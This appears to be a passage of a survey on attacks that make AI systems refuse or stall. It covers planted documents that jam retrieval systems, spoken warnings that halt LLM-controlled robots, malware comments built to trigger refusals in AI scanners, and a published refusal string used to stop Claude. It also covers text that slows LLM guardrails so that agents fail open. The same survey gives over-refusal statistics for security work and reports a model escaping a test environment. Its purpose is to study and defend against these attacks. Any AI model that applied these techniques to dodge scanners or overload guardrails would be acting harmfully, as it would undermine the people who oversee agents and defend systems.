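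The team took 100 questions from each of two public collections and had the system retrieve five documents per question. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and other settings. The system never retrieved a planted document for an unrelated question.

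Not all of these refusals involve a safety mode. The team tried to elicit replies saying that there was too little information, that an answer might be harmful, or that it might be false. Success rates were broadly similar for all three. However, the replies varied widely and often did not resemble the intended one, so the results do not show how many questions safety behaviour jammed.

Shafran and colleagues also argue that models with better safety scores are easier to jam, since these scores partly reward reluctance to answer. Of three small models, Llama 2 7B had the best overall score on one set of safety tests and was the easiest to jam. This is thin evidence, because three models are very few and rankings from other safety benchmarks did not match the jamming results.

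Larger models were harder to jam in these tests. Documents made for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also attacked three commercial models directly, using only ten questions for each, and jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

One defence, rewording the user's question, cut the jamming rate to between 2% and 16%, but the system also lost some answers it would otherwise have given. The planted documents were also easy to detect by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, which averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. An attacker could try to avoid detection by writing more natural text, but the team left this to later research.

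*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) retested three jamming methods from the 2024 paper on GPT-4o mini and found both higher and lower success rates. On one collection, the methods made the system reply that it didn't know in 85%, 87% and 59% of cases. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the retest must have used several planted documents per question. Its retrieval scores were 0.75 to 0.83, and a single planted document among five retrieved could score at most 0.33.

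When the team added five more correct texts for each question, the success rates fell to 3%, 5% and 1%. A well-stocked database may therefore be a good defence, but the experiment probably overstates the benefit. Each added text began with the question itself, so the system was very likely to retrieve it. Real documents that contain the answer would not usually match the question so closely.

In the original database, two methods that change how the system uses retrieved documents cut jamming to 8% or less, but the system then answered only 73% to 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% without an attack. A perplexity filter made no difference, even against the kind of document that had stood out clearly in the 2024 test.

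### Planted documents and newer models

Other attacks on retrieval systems target safety behaviour. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted text that made a model refuse to answer when the system retrieved it. GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions from one collection and about 25% from each of two others, all of which it had answered before the attack. In this version, the attacker knew the questions but could not query the system. The team could also write a single text that affected several questions when they had full knowledge of how the system retrieved documents.

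Newer models resist these methods better. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table compares the oldest model family tested with GPT-5.2 on one set of questions. The filter tries to remove documents that contain prompt injection.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with filter | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
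|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming method of Shafran and colleagues | 63.7% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Method of Suo and colleagues | 74.8% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Both older methods leave text that a filter can look for, such as an instruction to the model or an odd string. Li and colleagues developed an attack that needs neither. The attacker plants a document that makes the subject of a harmless question look too risky to discuss, so the model refuses under its own safety criteria.

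Different companies train their models to refuse for many of the same reasons, and the attack exploits this. An attacker can test a document on one model, then use it against a system they have never queried. Across all nine models and three collections, the attack's success rate with the filter on was 67% higher, in relative terms, than the average for the best older attack in each setting. Attacks therefore seem to have transferred poorly in the 2024 studies because of the methods used at the time, and current systems may not have the same protection.

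### Warnings that stop a robot

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measured both ordinary and adversarial false positives on the same models. In its simulations, a model controls a home robot using a camera image, the user's instructions and a transcript of nearby speech. The attacker only has to get a short spoken warning into the transcript, for example by hiding a loudspeaker in the room.

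The four models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. They stopped the robot by mistake in fewer than 0.5% of trials without a planted warning, and stopped it in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials with one. The higher figures cover a range of warnings, including some that the models mostly ignored, such as those about hazards that the camera should have shown.

A false warning can use the same words as a true one, so no rule based on the words alone can separate them. Steinberg and Gal tried several instructions that told the models to be more careful about what they heard. The instruction to treat all audio as unreliable reduced stops from an average of 68% to 12% for the attacker's five most effective warnings, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings.

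Some robots also lost time without stopping. Under the same instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it interrupted its task to acknowledge the warning. It often did this without an attack too, so the attack caused only part of the disruption.

Safety training may not be the main cause of these stops. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL with the effects of that training removed, and the rate of stopping barely changed, from 13.8% to 14.5%. They attribute the result, at least in Qwen, to the model's general tendency to follow instructions. Xue and colleagues explain chatbot refusals differently, but the behaviour is also different, because the robot is obeying a warning while the chatbot is declining a request.

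Steinberg and Gal recommend checking warnings outside the language model. A separate component could verify who is speaking before the transcript reaches the model, or a hardware safety system could handle emergencies independently. They did not test either approach, and their results come from a simulation with computer-generated images.

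## Planted text that stops AI malware scanners and assistants

Laboratory studies had already shown that planted text could make language models refuse harmless requests. In 2026, malware authors began hiding text in their own files that seemed intended to do the same to AI security tools.

### From false reassurance to refusal

The earliest known text of this kind was meant to make AI tools classify malware as safe. It appears at the top of FRUITSHELL, a script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The text is a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code. It is addressed to AI tools and states that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report for the security group Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four authors.

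Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes tests of false safety claims in short pieces of code. For most of the less advanced models, excessive claims made detection more likely because they looked suspicious. Cloudflare had not yet tested longer files or comments scattered through the code.

The "Hades" malware of June 2026 belongs to a family called Shai-Hulud, which steals passwords and access keys from software developers. The attackers can use a stolen key to publish more infected code. Hades spread through packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. According to SC Media, the security company Socket reported 37 malicious files in 19 packages on PyPI, a registry for Python code, and another 23 package versions the next day. Some of the packages were real biology research tools that the attackers had altered, and others had names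 similar to those of popular packages.

Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the main malware file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The disguised malware starts after the comment. Endor Labs' separate analysis, *Shai Hulud Hades wave hits six PyPI bioinformatics packages*, found that the comment filled the first 99 lines of a file of about 5.4 million bytes. The comment does nothing when the program runs, so its only plausible audience is an AI model or a person reading the code.

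The security company ESET found a simpler version, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script that the group UAC-0099 used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. One comment contained a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloaded MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses, to install more malware. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, describes UAC-0099 as a Russia-aligned group that has handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 also checked whether ordinary malware analysis tools were running, so it may simply have added AI to the tools it tries to avoid.

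Attackers have also tried to prevent a verdict without triggering a safeguard. ESET mentions a package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can process at once. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Mac malware that tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors.

### How a refusal becomes a clean result

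Planted text gets malware past a scanner only if the model reads the file, a safeguard fires, the scanner receives no verdict, and the software around the model treats the missing verdict as a clean one.

A typical AI scanner gives a model standing instructions to act as a malware analyst, then pastes in the suspicious file. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the model receives the instructions and the file as one continuous text. It cannot reliably tell where the instructions end and the file begins, so it also reads the comment that a computer would skip.

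A comment that asks for weapon instructions can stop the analysis even if the model doesn't obey it, because the model may refuse the whole task. A separate safety classifier may also react to the forbidden subject without accounting for the request to analyze the file. Cohen notes that a classifier checking the whole file will find the text wherever it is. An AI agent that reads the file in order may stop before it reaches any code if the text comes first.

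The scanner then receives a refusal instead of an analysis, and may not recognise the refusal because Claude's refusals arrive as ordinary replies. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns developers that Anthropic adds no explanatory message when a classifier interrupts an answer. A program could therefore miss a refusal if it checks only for errors and not for the marker described in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*. *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, a developer's guide from May 2026, describes an application that logged a refusal as a normal answer and showed it to the user.

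The effect of a refusal depends on how the company has set up its scanner. A company that blocks a package only if the model reports malware will install the malicious package, because a refusal contains no such report. The same refusal keeps the package out if the company requires the model to state that it has examined the file and found nothing wrong.

This last step is the decisive fault because it treats a missing analysis as approval. It is also the easiest step for defenders to change. The attacker writes the file and the AI provider usually controls the safeguard, but the company that runs the scanner decides how to treat a file that has no verdict. In the first section's terms, the first company's scanner fails open.

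Holding back every refused file also has a drawback, because someone then has to examine each one. ESET warns that attackers could push AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay.

### One malicious file, several models

Cohen's article reports that JFrog, a company that sells software security tools, tested such a file directly. The file came from the same broad Shai-Hulud campaign as Hades, and its opening text resembled classified documents about weapon systems. JFrog gave the file to several models through chatbots, APIs (the connections other software uses to reach a model), and the coding agent Claude Code, and also on a local computer.

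| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked by every route tested |
| Gemini, through its chatbot | Found the malware |
| Gemini, through its API | Blocked |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, run locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

The planted text did not mislead the models that were blocked. The team saw their answers identify the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the safeguard replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal.

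Cohen concludes that the results depended much more on whether a safeguard came before the analysis than on the models' ability. Gemini's two results support this. ChatGPT's result fits less well because OpenAI runs its own safety checks, so a safeguard may well have been present but not triggered. If so, the companies' safeguards may differ in how they treat dangerous text submitted for analysis.

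The test used a single file, and Cohen warns that the results reflect particular settings and will change as companies adjust their safeguards. He doesn't say how many times he repeated the test or report a run with the planted text removed. Some safeguards block requests to analyse ordinary malware, so without that comparison the test can't show how many of the blocks the planted text caused.

An informal test of the Hades file has the same gap. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file, and the chat paused. The article calls this "by no means scientific". It also raises the concern that a developer who asks an AI assistant about a package might be told it is safe. But a paused chat shows the developer that something went wrong, so the danger is greater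 in automated systems, where nobody may see the pause.

### Attempts and proven successes

None of these reports identifies a working security system that approved malware because of a planted refusal trigger. Socket describes what the Hades comment could do in "weak pipelines", and ESET calls GuardBreaker an attempt. The Hades packages reached public registries, but this doesn't show that the comment helped.

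A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, asked whether Socket's own AI scanner had withstood the planted text. Socket had reported that the scanner correctly described one malicious package, a fake add-on for the AI toolkit LangChain. But that package searched the victim's computer for the file that opens with the planted text and did not contain the file itself. The result therefore doesn't show how the scanner would have responded to the text.

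The broadest measurements come from Fetterman, who studied 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In his tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. The samples also include attempts to persuade a model to classify malware as clean, so this figure is not a success rate for refusal triggers alone. A technique that usually fails may still appeal to an attacker, because adding a comment takes almost no effort.

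Planted text can also reveal the malware. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable for a model to respond to it, so defenders can search for it. Cohen recommends treating any attempt to manipulate an analyser as a warning sign. Older detection methods still work. One clue in JFrog's sample was a script that ran automatically during installation, although the package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything.

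None of these reports describes a change that Anthropic or Google made in response to the planted weapons text. OpenAI and Anthropic let verified security professionals apply for looser cybersecurity safeguards, but this may not help against Hades or GuardBreaker, because the planted text is about weapons and could set off a different safeguard. Verification also checks who is using the model, but the trigger is in a file that someone else wrote.

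### A test string that stopped Claude

Until 2026, anyone who wanted to stop a Claude model could use a much more reliable trigger that Anthropic itself had published. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* addressed developers who needed to test how their software handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic provided a fixed string of characters that always caused a refusal, so developers could run these tests without writing a prohibited request.

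clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check that the programs work. Both give a predictable alarm, but an antivirus program can usually set aside one file and carry on. The string ended Claude's work on everything else in the conversation.

Claude also responded to the string when it appeared in text from strangers. Frichette lists places where an attacker could put it, including support tickets, wiki pages, computer logs and group chats. An application that used Claude to sort tickets or review code could stop working as soon as it read the string. If a company used Claude to check messages for rule violations, a user might add the string to their own messages to stop the check from finishing. Frichette also cites malware that has used the technique.

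The refusals could continue because each new request to a chatbot normally includes the earlier conversation. If the tenth message in a customer support chat contains the string, the application sends it again with the eleventh, and Claude refuses again. Asking a harmless question doesn't help, and neither does restarting the application if it reloads the saved history. Someone has to remove the tenth message or start a new conversation.

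Starting a new conversation is not enough if the application collects the string again. clawtom describes a case from March 2026 in which somebody put the string on the Wikipedia discussion page of an AI agent. The agent ran on a schedule, and its session ended each time it fetched the page. The person who planted the string only had to edit a public page and did not need access to the agent.

The blogger Aphyr, frustrated by AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of a personal website as a defence. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page there, the chat paused with a notice that the safety filters of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flagged it. Claude ignored the string in some parts of a page, and it often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one, so the change would take days to have its full effect. Aphyr's test doesn't show that the string reduced spam, and the string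 would also have stopped ordinary readers from using Claude to summarise the site.

By May 2026, according to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer had this effect. But Anthropic's current documentation, which includes example code for Claude Opus 5.5, still warns that refusals will continue if an application doesn't reset the conversation. Other text that triggers a classifier could therefore have the same lasting effect, though less reliably. It would also be harder to filter out than one exact string, because an attacker can word a request about weapons in many ways.

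### Strong refusals or badly built pipelines

Security researchers disagree about how much refusals themselves are to blame. In *The safety penalty*, also written for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that safeguards designed for the general public hinder security work. His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model, delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that most organisations lack the expertise to switch so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

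In that case, the request for help was enough to trigger the refusal, without any planted text. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems in a competition, suggests that such refusals were common in older models. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack, but none about reading logs. The study counts vague answers as refusals, so some of these users did get a partial reply.

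Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't seem to help. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Requests that mention authorisation might concern more sensitive work, so the team removed these statements from the refused requests and tried again. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the true effect may be smaller. The result still matters for automated scanners, whose standing instructions often state that the model is doing security work. The team also warns that an agent can't always rephrase a refused request as a person would, and may report a task as complete when it isn't.

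Fetterman puts more weight on how companies build their tools. He advises them to keep using AI, but to make sure it treats text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. ESET argues that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that code should be checked further when a model gives no answer.

Fetterman's advice addresses text that a model might obey, but it may not prevent a refusal. Cohen also recommends clearly marking the file as material for analysis, but he says a separate safeguard examines the entire input, which still includes the weapons text. A company that builds a scanner can ensure that a refusal never counts as approval, but it may be unable to prevent the refusal.

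The two sides partly agree. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and either keep an alternative ready or use a model that doesn't refuse. Keeping an alternative ready is also good design. A better pipeline would stop a Hades comment from getting a package approved. It would not have made Hugging Face's first model cooperate, though a prepared alternative could have shortened the delay. Using a model that never refuses would remove this trigger, but a planted claim that the file is harmless might still mislead the model.

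In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse less are better at finding and fixing security flaws in code. They compared ordinary models from the Gemma and Qwen families with public versions that others had modified to refuse less. On tasks such as detecting and locating flaws, both versions usually gave usable answers, so outright refusals were not the main problem. The ordinary Gemma model was often better at detecting a flaw and naming its type when the request used neutral language. This advantage could shrink or disappear when the request mentioned authorisation or used more security terms.

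The modified Gemma model did much better at writing repairs for flaws in Java programs:

| Share of proposed repairs | Ordinary Gemma | Modified Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Judged usable | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Could be applied to the program | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Produced a program that compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |

A repair that compiles may still leave the flaw in place, so the last row isn't a success rate. In the Qwen family, the modified version's first guess at the faulty line was right 6.95% of the time, compared with 4.10% for the ordinary version. Neither version would be much use to someone who had to find the flaw quickly.

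These results give Bianco's argument some support for repair work, but not for every kind of security task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the modification may also have changed more than the models' willingness to answer. They deliberately left out the separate filters that AI companies place around their models, so the study can't show how much security work is lost to safeguards like those that blocked Claude and Gemini in JFrog's test.

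## Safety checks that are overloaded: failing open or failing closed

A malware scanner that treats its model's refusal as a clean result fails open even though the model replied. A safety check can also give no verdict because it is too slow or has stopped working, and an attacker may be able to slow it down on purpose.

### Where the check sits in an agent's loop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far, including the results of earlier actions, and proposes its next action, such as running a command or clicking a button. A guardrail is an automated check on this process. Microsoft lists four places to put one: on the user's request, the action the agent proposes, the content a tool sends back, and the final output.

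A guardrail on an agent's proposed actions has to run before each action because some actions, such as deleting files or sending money, are hard to undo. One check at the start of the task would not be enough, since the same command can be harmless at one step and dangerous at another. Many developers use a language model as the guardrail because, unlike a list of banned commands, it can take the context into account. But a model takes longer than a list, and the agent must wait for it. The context may also include text that strangers wrote.

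Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a check. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several paid plans, so a classifier now reviews many actions that users previously had to approve. It skips some low-risk actions, including most file edits in the user's working folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%.

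### What current systems do without a verdict

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that fails open. The filter checks requests to OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, along with the models' replies. If it is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered. The response contains an error message saying so, but the customer's software has to look for it.

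Claude Code fails closed. Anthropic states that an action does not run if its server returns no verdict on it, for example because the check timed out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops working on the request until the user sends another message.

Anthropic warns that the classifier can also fail to return a verdict when text already in the conversation triggers a separate safety filter, which then refuses the classifier's request. As with a refusal in a chat, retrying doesn't help, so the user has to start a new conversation or approve the action manually.

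Some programs fail open in ways that are easy to overlook. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a 2026 study of software that relies on model replies, examined an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check uses a model to decide whether to allow an action, deny it or ask the user. Five of the six code paths allow the action, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would block the action if they received an error, but by then the check has turned the error into an ordinary approval.

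A single product can also fail closed in some cases and open in others. By default, a guardrail from the software company Fiddler blocks requests when its server is unreachable but lets them through when one of its internal checks times out. A customer who tested only the first kind of failure might wrongly conclude that the product always fails closed.

### How much planted text can slow a guardrail

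*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider could slow guardrails that use a language model. The attacker can put text where an agent may later read it, such as a web page or public code repository. The attacker can't choose the user's task, make the agent visit the page, or see or change the guardrail, but can practise on an open guardrail model. The attack works by delaying the verdict, so it can succeed even if the guardrail eventually blocks the action.

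The team first tested eight models as guardrails outside a working agent, using three collections of agent tasks. With the planted text, the models' reasoning was 13 to 63 times as long as with harmless text of similar length. The paper reports this as an increase in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but the team counted characters. The eight models were the open model on which the team had developed the text and seven others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Six earlier methods of slowing language models lengthened Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning by at most 20%.

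Similar growth ratios can produce reasoning of very different lengths. GPT-4o mini's reasoning grew 24-fold in one test, to about 20,000 characters. Qwen3.5 9B already reasoned at length about harmless text, so a 26-fold increase brought its reasoning to about 520,000 characters.

The team then tested four kinds of working agent. Latency in the table is the guardrail's response time. For the coding agent and the group of agents, the figures come from placing the planted text where it produced the largest increase.

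| Agent | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Reasoning tokens | 26 times | 36 times |
| Group of cooperating agents | Latency | 8 times | 148 times |
| Web agent | Latency | 28 times | 131 times |
| Desktop agent | Latency | 14 times | – |

The 148-fold increase came from a single check that took 731 seconds (just over 12 minutes), and it was far above the average increase of 8-fold. In the group of agents, the average increase in tokens varied by subject, from 1.3 times for legal tasks to 12.3 times for healthcare tasks. The web agent's largest increase came from a checkout task, in which the guardrail took about 22 minutes over 15 steps.

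For the coding agent, the paper reports that planted text raises the guardrail's total time on a task from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The longer time appears to be an estimate, since it equals 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each, multiplied by the average increase in tokens. The planted text also caused adversarial false positives, in which the guardrail gave some legitimate actions medium or high risk ratings that would block them. In normal use, it rated no action as high-risk. The file containing the text stays in the repository, so it can affect other developers later.

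The desktop result is weaker evidence for this kind of attack. The desktop agent's guardrail had learned to give short answers, which made it resistant to planted text alone. The team got the 14-fold increase by also forcing the guardrail to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which seems to require more control than the attacker in the study has.

Zhou and colleagues did not test the guardrails in commercial coding agents, and some of those may be less exposed. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it removes the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. Text planted there would not reach the classifier directly.

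### Delays for other users of a shared guardrail

Several agents may share a guardrail because running a separate model for each would cost more. In one of the team's tests, a supervising agent gave work to four others, and their shared guardrail handled one request at a time. When planted text reached one of the four, the group's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the agents that had received only harmless material waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

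*Clairvoyant* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests to language models, explains that when a server handles one request at a time, a short request has to wait for the long one ahead of it to finish. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. If a safety check normally takes 5 seconds and the one ahead of it has 10 minutes left, the shorter check takes 10 minutes and 5 seconds.

Many servers reduce this problem with continuous batching, which generates replies to several requests together, a token at a time, so that a new request can join immediately. However, each active request takes up memory, and a busy service may need tens of gigabytes of it, which smaller local systems may not have.

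Batching can remove most of the delay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 40 short requests sent alone with the same 40 sent alongside eight long ones. The long requests increased the median time for a short request by 2% to 7%. The slowest short requests took at most 4% longer, although under a common rule of thumb they should have taken two to ten times as long.

The 23.3% loss therefore applies to a guardrail that handles requests one at a time, and a batched one might do much better. But the long requests in the batching experiment were only 800 tokens, while the longest guardrail reply in the attack exceeded 82,000. Enough replies of that length could fill the server's memory, which neither study tested. Batching also doesn't help when a request burdens the software that schedules all requests. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*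 (2026) describes this separate problem.

### Filters, stronger models and time limits

Zhou and colleagues considered three defences. The first was a filter that checks text for prompt injection before the guardrail reads it. It scored the planted text below 0.001 and familiar injection attempts at 1.0. Because the planted text reads like ordinary prose, the team expects filters that look for odd wording or banned phrases to miss it too, but they report no tests of those filters.

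The second defence was to use a more capable model as the guardrail. The team argues that this makes the problem worse because stronger models follow instructions more faithfully, but its results are too mixed to establish this. In the standalone tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a larger increase than GPT-4o mini. In the web test, however, the same planted text increased latency 28-fold for GPT-4o mini and only 7-fold for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Every model in both tests was affected.

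The third defence was to limit the tokens or time the guardrail could use. The system then needs a rule to either block or allow actions when the guardrail reaches the limit without a verdict. The team tried both rules on the web agent, which had completed five of ten shopping tasks without an attack. With a 30-second limit that blocked unreviewed actions, the agent completed three tasks, and 34 of its 55 actions were blocked. When the limit let unreviewed actions through, the agent completed six tasks, but with only ten tasks, the gain of one over the original five could easily be chance.

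Letting actions through created a risk that the completion figures don't measure. During the checkout task, 10 checks timed out in 11 steps, and the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. The payment was part of the assigned task, so it did no harm, but a fraudulent one could have gone through the same way.

The paper calls it "plausible" that delaying a guardrail could lead to bypassing it when the system fails open, but its main claim doesn't depend on this. It reports that the guardrail for the group of agents eventually passed malicious content it would normally block, after using up its token budget, but doesn't say how often this happened.

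### Comparing the costs of the two rules

An operator can choose between the rules by comparing their expected costs. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, given that the check has returned no verdict. Let L_h be the loss if a harmful request goes through, and L_b the cost of blocking a good one. Failing open costs p·L_h on average, because only harmful requests cause a loss. Failing closed costs (1 − p)·L_b, because only good requests do. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when:

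p·L_h > (1 − p)·L_b

Suppose that blocking a good request causes a loss of 1 unit (L_b) and letting a harmful one through causes a loss of 500 (L_h). If one unchecked request in 1,000 is harmful, p is 0.001. The average loss per request is then 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 for failing open and 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 for failing closed, so failing open causes the smaller loss. If half of the unchecked requests are harmful, the average loss is 250 for failing open and 0.5 for failing closed. The two losses are equal when p = L_b / (L_h + L_b), which is 1/501 here, or about 0.2%.

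This calculation works for ordinary breakdowns, because they don't make harmful requests more likely. But if the system fails open, an attacker has a reason to overload the check and send harmful requests while it is down, which raises p. If the system fails closed, an attacker can't use the overload to get harmful requests through, but one who wants to disrupt the service can delay checks on other people's good requests. So p depends on which rule the operator has chosen.

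The table continues the example for one day. On a normal day, ten requests get no verdict. In the second row, an attacker adds ten harmful requests. In the third, an attacker instead makes 5,000 of other people's requests time out.

| Situation | Requests without a verdict | p | Total cost of failing open | Total cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 0.001 | 5 | 10 |
| Attack on a system that fails open | 20 | about 0.5 | 5,005 | 10 |
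| Attack on a system that fails closed | 5,000 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 4,995 |

Under each attack, the operator's chosen rule leads to a greater loss than the alternative would. An operator who fails open because that loses less on a normal day could lose 5,005. Switching permanently to failing closed prevents that loss but allows the attack in the third row, so no fixed rule is safe in every case.

The two rules aren't always equally bad. If a harmful request would cause a loss of 500,000 units instead of 500, failing closed leads to the smaller loss in all three rows. An attacker could still cause 4,995 units of disruption, but the operator may reasonably accept that to avoid a much larger loss. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents that fails closed. The agents stop acting if they lose contact for too long with the service that confirms their rules.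 The paper acknowledges that an attacker who keeps that connection cut can halt every agent in the affected area.

The paper applies the same choice to medical monitoring and control of the energy grid, where stopping can be dangerous. There, L_b could be close to L_h, and failing closed would be much harder to justify. The harm from blocking can also grow with time, since a monitor that stops for an hour is a bigger problem than one that misses a single reading.

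An operator can choose whether checks fail open or closed separately for each kind of action, as *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes, or ask a person to decide when the automated check can't. A person can approve good actions that would otherwise be blocked, but the check is weaker if people approve requests by habit, as the testers who missed more than 86% of dangerous commands seem to have done.

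## Driverless cars that can be made to stop

A driverless car that fails closed may stop in the middle of traffic, whereas a digital agent usually just leaves a task unfinished. An attacker may be able to cause such a stop without access to the car's software, because the car has to react to whatever is on or near the road.

### What the car does when it can't continue

Engineers call the car's restricted state a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) cites the definition from the standards body SAE, which is a condition to which a user or the driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. What the vehicle does depends on the fault. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition*. A car with a minor sensor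 fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

A stop that counts as "minimal" risk can still be dangerous. Another driver can run into a car that has stopped in a traffic lane, or swerve into oncoming traffic to get around it, and an ambulance may not get past. Stanford CIS (2022), a law and technology centre, published a proposal to separate the stop that a system can manage from the stop that people should expect of it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, so it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the proposal would still count this as a failure of the driving system. Otherwise the standard would be circular, because any system that can stop at all would meet it.

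Once a driverless car stops itself, a person usually has to get it moving again. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that these cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). If the remote assistant can't get the car moving, a company crew, police officer or firefighter has to deal with it in person. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a video of a robotaxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Remote assistants intervened twice and made things worse, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes before a road crew arrived.

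### The traffic cone protests

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began encouraging people to disable robotaxis from Waymo and General Motors' Cruise by placing traffic cones on their hoods. NPR (2023) described two masked people doing this to an empty car. Its side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. The protesters expected it to remain there until someone removed the cone.

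The protesters wanted to draw attention to a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, on whether to let both companies expand across the city and charge fares. They complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles and watched the public. Mission Local followed a group that took 45 minutes to stop one Waymo and one Cruise in the middle of a street. In the group's experience, company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

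A Cruise spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet, but that deliberately obstructing cars could cause congestion for residents. Waymo called the protest vandalism, said the group misunderstood how the cars work, and promised to notify the police, in a statement in The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. The protesters spoke to NPR anonymously because they weren't sure whether their actions were legal.

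The City and County of San Francisco also criticised the cars in August 2023. Its *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) argued that eye contact, gestures and conversation at the scene resolve problems much faster than the companies' substitutes, such as remote advisers. Both companies kept expanding while the protests continued. Officials suspended Cruise's licence that October, but Fortune (2024) reports that this followed an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

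The protests are direct evidence from commercial cars on public streets. The method was limited because somebody had to walk up to each car and a crew could undo the effect in minutes.

### Planning software that is too cautious

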